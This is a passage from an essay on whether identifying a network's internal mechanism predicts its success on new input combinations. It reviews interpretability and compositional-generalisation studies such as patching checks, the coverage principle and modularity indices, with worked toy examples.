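Combining a swap with an ablation also helps, but the researcher has to choose carefully what to remove. In the toy network, setting the misleading direction to zero changes unit 2 as well as unit 1 and flips the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation seems to confirm the false result. Switching off units 1 and 2 completely leaves the output at 1, which shows that they aren't necessary. In a larger network, self-repair could produce the same result, so the researcher would need to restore the units in a corrupted run before ruling them out.

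## Does a shared mechanism guarantee success on new combinations?

Suppose a researcher has run all these controls and has correctly identified a mechanism that a network used for every sentence she tested. To conclude that the network will also get an untested sentence right, she needs three more premises:

1. The network uses the mechanism on the new sentence.
2. Each part of the mechanism receives activity that it can process correctly.
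3. Nothing else in the network overrides the result.

If the mechanism combines words correctly and all three premises are true, the network will get the new sentence right. But experiments give reasons to doubt each premise.

### The network may not use the mechanism

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studied transformers that run the same layers several times. Its questions followed a chain of relations from one entity to another, as in "the employer of the sister of Ann". Models trained on chains of up to 40 relations seemed to handle chains of 80. The experimenters patched activations into a run on a chain of 60 and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. This can happen if many people share an employer and many employers share a city, because the last steps then lead to the same place from many starting points. They rebuilt the data so that different starting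 points always led to different answers, so the model needed the whole chain to answer.

Even if these models had followed every step on short chains, we could not have assumed that they did so on long ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check this kind of assumption for each new input. One task was to determine whether an item's price fell between two limits. Llama 3 8B answered correctly on 96% of ordinary prompts, 91% of prompts with a different currency format and 80% of prompts with typos.

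Earlier work had found where the model represents whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. For each new prompt, the researchers copied the model's activity at these locations into its runs on several prompts it had already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts changed as the high-level model predicted, they took this as a sign that the model had also answered the new prompt correctly.

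When the currency format changed, this check scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's confidence. When the task was to name who receives something and the names were in another language, the figures were 99.7% and 77%. The check was the best method in eight of ten such comparisons.

These results suggest that when a model uses a known mechanism on an unfamiliar input, that is a good sign it will answer correctly. But the researchers had to run the model on each new prompt to check which mechanism it used, so they cannot use this check to predict which untried combinations will work. Huang and colleagues also found sites in early layers where swaps had strong effects but did not predict accuracy well. They think the model easily computed the variables at those sites whether or not it went on to answer correctly.

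### The parts may not fit together

The unit described earlier recognised "F" from the sum of three values. With any of the names "a", "b" and "c", the sum was 3 for "F" and 0 for "G". A new name, "d", could add (1, 1, 0) to the predicate's pattern, and these values don't cancel out. The pattern for "Gd" would then be (2, 0, 0), which adds up to 2. If the unit responds to anything above 1.5, it would treat "Gd" as a sentence about baldness. The network would be using the same mechanism as before, and the unit would be adding correctly, but the new name would have changed the sum.

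*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes this as familiar modules meeting at new interfaces. It proves that, for a particular type of model, recombination works if training included a compatible value wherever several modules constrain the same variable. In its experiments, the researchers withheld certain skills from training and then tried to restore them. On deeper problems, the models needed examples of the skills in combination as well as separately.

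In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) varied this kind of familiarity gradually. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Accuracy fell steadily as functions appeared in positions they had occupied less often in training, even for models that wrote out every intermediate result. Tang and colleagues' circuit failed in a similar way when the function word moved to the front.

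Giving a network cleanly separated inputs doesn't guarantee success on new combinations. In a task from *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025), a network has to draw a blob at a given place. Standard networks often failed on new combinations of the factors that define the blob, even when they received those factors as separate inputs.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports a much more successful design. It applies one module repeatedly to nested problems, such as (2 + 3) × 4, where the answer is 0 because only the last digit counts. After each step, the module turns its result into the code for a single symbol, so the next step always receives a familiar input. Models trained on problems with one or two levels of nesting solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30, in all three tasks. With 100 problems per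 depth, the error rate at any one depth could still be as high as about 3%, but accuracy showed no sign of declining as depth increased.

### Something else may override the result

Kumon and Yanaka's subnetwork got far more of the withheld sentences right than the whole network did, so the rest of the network must have interfered with an ability that the subnetwork's weights could support.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a milder case in small transformers that had to close nested brackets of different types. An attention head in the second layer looks for the most recent unclosed bracket. The models got only about 75% of the brackets right when the nesting was deeper than in training. Accuracy rose slightly when the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, so the small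 amounts of attention it normally gives to other brackets had evidently caused some of the errors.

A pathway that stays inactive during testing, like those Liu and Chen planted, could also take over on a new sentence. Experiments on the tested sentences alone would not show what it does when active.

### A valid abstraction that predicts wrongly

Even the description of the mechanism can depend on which inputs the researcher considers. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple example. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to an intermediate variable, then copies that variable to the output. The second input has no effect on the output. But if the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, the output always matches the second input as well.

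A researcher proposes a high-level model in which one input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. She matches the intermediate variable and the output with the right parts of the network, but matches the model's input with the network's second input.

| Inputs | Intervention | Network's output | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
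| 0, 0 | set the intermediate variable to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | set the intermediate variable to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | none | 0 | 1 |

The model is right in the first four rows, which cover the original range, so it counts as a valid abstraction there. It is wrong in the last two rows, where the inputs differ.

The researcher could make the same mistake in Evans's language if she tested only ten sentences, "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on, in which each name always goes with the same predicate. Suppose she thinks the *name* determines the property, so that "a" makes a sentence about baldness. When she copies the property from "Gb" into "Fa", the network outputs "John is happy", as her model predicts. She will discover her mistake only if she tries a sentence such as "Fb".

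The post's definition of abstraction covers only interventions on variables between the input and the output. If the researcher could also change the second input alone, she would see that the output stayed the same. But the two inputs would then be unequal, so she would already be testing the network outside the original range.

One commenter suggests that the explanation should state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the explanation good. The reply seems right, because the second input has no effect on the output even when it equals the first.

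Another, more general reply to the puzzle applies to any network. If a high-level model is a valid abstraction of a network over some number of inputs, one can always construct a second network that works identically on those inputs but adds 1 to its output on the next one. The high-level model is equally valid for both networks on the original inputs, but its prediction for the next input is wrong for at least one of them. The author agrees, and says that researchers need assumptions that rule such networks out.

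Training probably rarely produces a special rule for one untested input, since such a rule would not improve performance during training. Broader failures are still possible, like those Willkomm and colleagues found on chains of rules. Conversely, Friedman and colleagues show that a simplified description of a model can lead researchers to underestimate how well it generalises. They reduced the activity that guides their bracket-matching head to as few as four dimensions, and the model's predictions on familiar structures hardly changed. On new structures, the original model was almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

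### Predicting accuracy from modularity

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi try to quantify the link between mechanism and accuracy. Their Compositional Modularity Index, estimated with activation patching, measures how consistently a network's intermediate activity responds when one component of the input changes. For example, replacing "walk" with "jump" should affect the network's internal activity in much the same way in "walk twice" as in "walk left".

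One theorem bounds how much worse a network does on new combinations than on ordinary unseen items. If the index is at least *M* on the training data, the extra loss is at most a constant times (1 − *M*), plus terms that account for limited data. With an index of 0.9, raising the constant from 1 to 5 would raise the extra loss allowed by the first term from 10 percentage points to 50.

The theorem has to assume something about the new combinations, because the index depends only on the training data. Two networks that work identically on the training data have the same index, even if one of them adds 1 to its output on all other inputs. The assumptions therefore have to exclude that second network. They could require later layers to respond to new combinations much as they respond to familiar ones, but this is close to assuming that the parts will fit together.

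The experiments measured the index in four transformer designs on SCAN and COGS. Its correlation with accuracy on new combinations was 0.94, so it accounted for about 88% of the variation in accuracy. The index also rose earlier in training in designs that favour modularity. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance at less than one in a million. With only eight data points, one for each design on each benchmark, that probability would be about one in 2,000, so the calculation must include several measurements for each pairing, and these may not be independent. Some other property of a design could also produce both a high index and high accuracy.

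*Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* measures how far the representation of a whole expression departs from a fixed combination of the representations of its parts. In small transformers, this departure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations.

To find out whether such properties cause better generalisation, researchers have to change them. In *The Spurious Composition Problem*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues changed a related property, how much information the representation of one part contains about the parts that occur with it. Penalising this leakage during training improved accuracy on new combinations by 30–46 percentage points over the strongest alternative. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other things about the networks.

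### The coverage principle

How far a mechanism generalises also depends on the training data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from fragments that a learner can treat as interchangeable. For example, suppose the training data gives the same capital for "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing Houston". If it also gives the state flower for the first phrase, a learner could substitute the second phrase and infer the state flower for Houston.

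The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that such substitutions can reach from it. According to the principle, a learner that generalises only through these substitutions cannot be relied on outside the coverage. The principle is nearly true by definition, and a later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, uses coverage to define pattern matching.

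The experiments are more informative. The researchers trained transformers to answer questions made of three symbols. One table mapped the first two symbols to an intermediate symbol, and another mapped that symbol and the third to the answer. The researchers used 50 symbols and filled both tables at random to remove other regularities. The training data contained only the questions and final answers.

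Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, the chance level with 50 symbols. This is unsurprising, because no learner could have known the table entries these questions needed. Their values were random, and they had played no part in training.

With 5,000 training examples, the coverage already included every test question that used only familiar table entries. Yet even with 10,000 examples, the models were slow to learn questions for which the data contained little evidence that two fragments were interchangeable. They learned much faster when the two fragments had appeared in several of the same contexts.

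Chang and colleagues also found that when two pairs of symbols led to the same intermediate symbol, the model produced similar activity for them in a middle layer. Causal tracing indicated that the model used this activity to answer. The similarity was greater where there was more evidence for the substitution, and absent outside the coverage. So the model had a shared state that worked in many combinations, but it could not map an unfamiliar pair of symbols to that state.

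A theorem gives how much data such a learner needs. With *n* symbols, the number of examples grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*, where *k* is the number of shared contexts the learner needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. The exponent is 2 if one context is enough and 2.25 if it takes two. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required about 4.8 times as much data. For three-step questions the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the symbols required six times as much data. Writing out the intermediate steps reduced the exponent to 1.76 and the increase in data to 3.4 times. Models with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights gave about the same results.

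Chang and colleagues mention two ways a network could generalise beyond its coverage. It could use a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or it could apply the same operation at several places in a problem. The network that handled 30 levels of nesting generalised in the second way.

But a network can also fail when the training data contains everything it needs. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on sequences of six functions, each of which replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table. Models that saw only the final results had 0% accuracy on withheld sequences, even sequences of two functions. Yet the training data usually contained enough information to work out the missing results. Suppose it includes "A then B", "A then D" and "C then B". Applying "C then B", undoing "A then B" and then applying "A then D" gives the result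 of "C then D". Models that learned to write out the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

Adding a function that does nothing made the models without intermediate results nearly perfect too. Many new sequences then had the same effect as a training sequence, just as "A, nothing, B" has the same effect as "nothing, A, B". In a separate experiment with functions such as sorting, accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence and 70% when all of them did. So a model can score well on withheld sequences by learning what whole sequences do, without learning what each function contributes.

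Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of computer programs. Further training helped substantially when it included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but very little otherwise.

*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* argues that such failures come from how networks represent the parts, not from gaps in coverage. A network designed to keep words separate from the relations between them scored 99.2% on SCAN's "jump" test after four examples, while a comparable network scored 38.3%. The better network also had extra training signals and a grammar to guide it at test time, so its separate representations may not explain the whole difference. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.9 between separation and accuracy, but it used only four data points, and unrelated measures would produce a correlation that strong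 about one time in ten.

### Success without an identifiable mechanism

The opposite question is whether a network could do well on new combinations without an identifiable shared mechanism. Chang and colleagues came close to such a case when they changed their task so that the second symbol affected both steps. After very long training, a model got 96% of the new combinations right. It had a different state for each combination of the intermediate symbol and the second symbol, rather than a common state for all the pairs that led to the same intermediate symbol.

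There was little sharing left in this model. In the original task, each intermediate symbol can group about 35 of the familiar pairs. When the second symbol must also match, the average group contains only about 1.4 pairs, so the model had nearly a separate state for every pair. But it had also trained on about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps, so the 96% is weak evidence that a network can generalise widely in this way.

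A network with a separate state for every pair makes little use of information about the individual parts, which is one reason not to call such success compositional. Its success gives no reason to expect it to handle a new pair. Karuturi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network can avoid losing accuracy on new combinations only if its representation of each part contains no information about the parts it is combined with.

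That theorem depends on what counts as the representation of a part. The pattern across the three units that coded "F" also revealed the name, although the next unit used only their sum. A researcher who examined the whole pattern would find leakage even though the network recognised "F" perfectly.

Under Duneau's definition, which concerns only the function a model computes, a network can count as compositional even if nobody has found the mechanism. Finding a suitable decomposition of the model may be very difficult, so a failed search is weak evidence that none exists.

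If the range of sentences is large enough, a network that gets them all right must share *something* between them. Suppose a version of Evans's language has a million names and a million predicates, with arbitrary meanings. A list of its trillion sentence meanings would take about five terabytes, and a list of its word meanings about five megabytes. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can hold only two gigabytes, so if it gets every sentence right, it cannot have stored the meanings separately, even if nobody can find what the sentences share.

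This argument doesn't show that the shared states correspond to words, because a network could also save space by sharing information between larger groups of sentences. Evans's learning test could provide further evidence. If the network learned a new name from one sentence and then understood the other 999,999 sentences containing it, we would have a strong case for calling its generalisation compositional, even if nobody could locate the mechanism.
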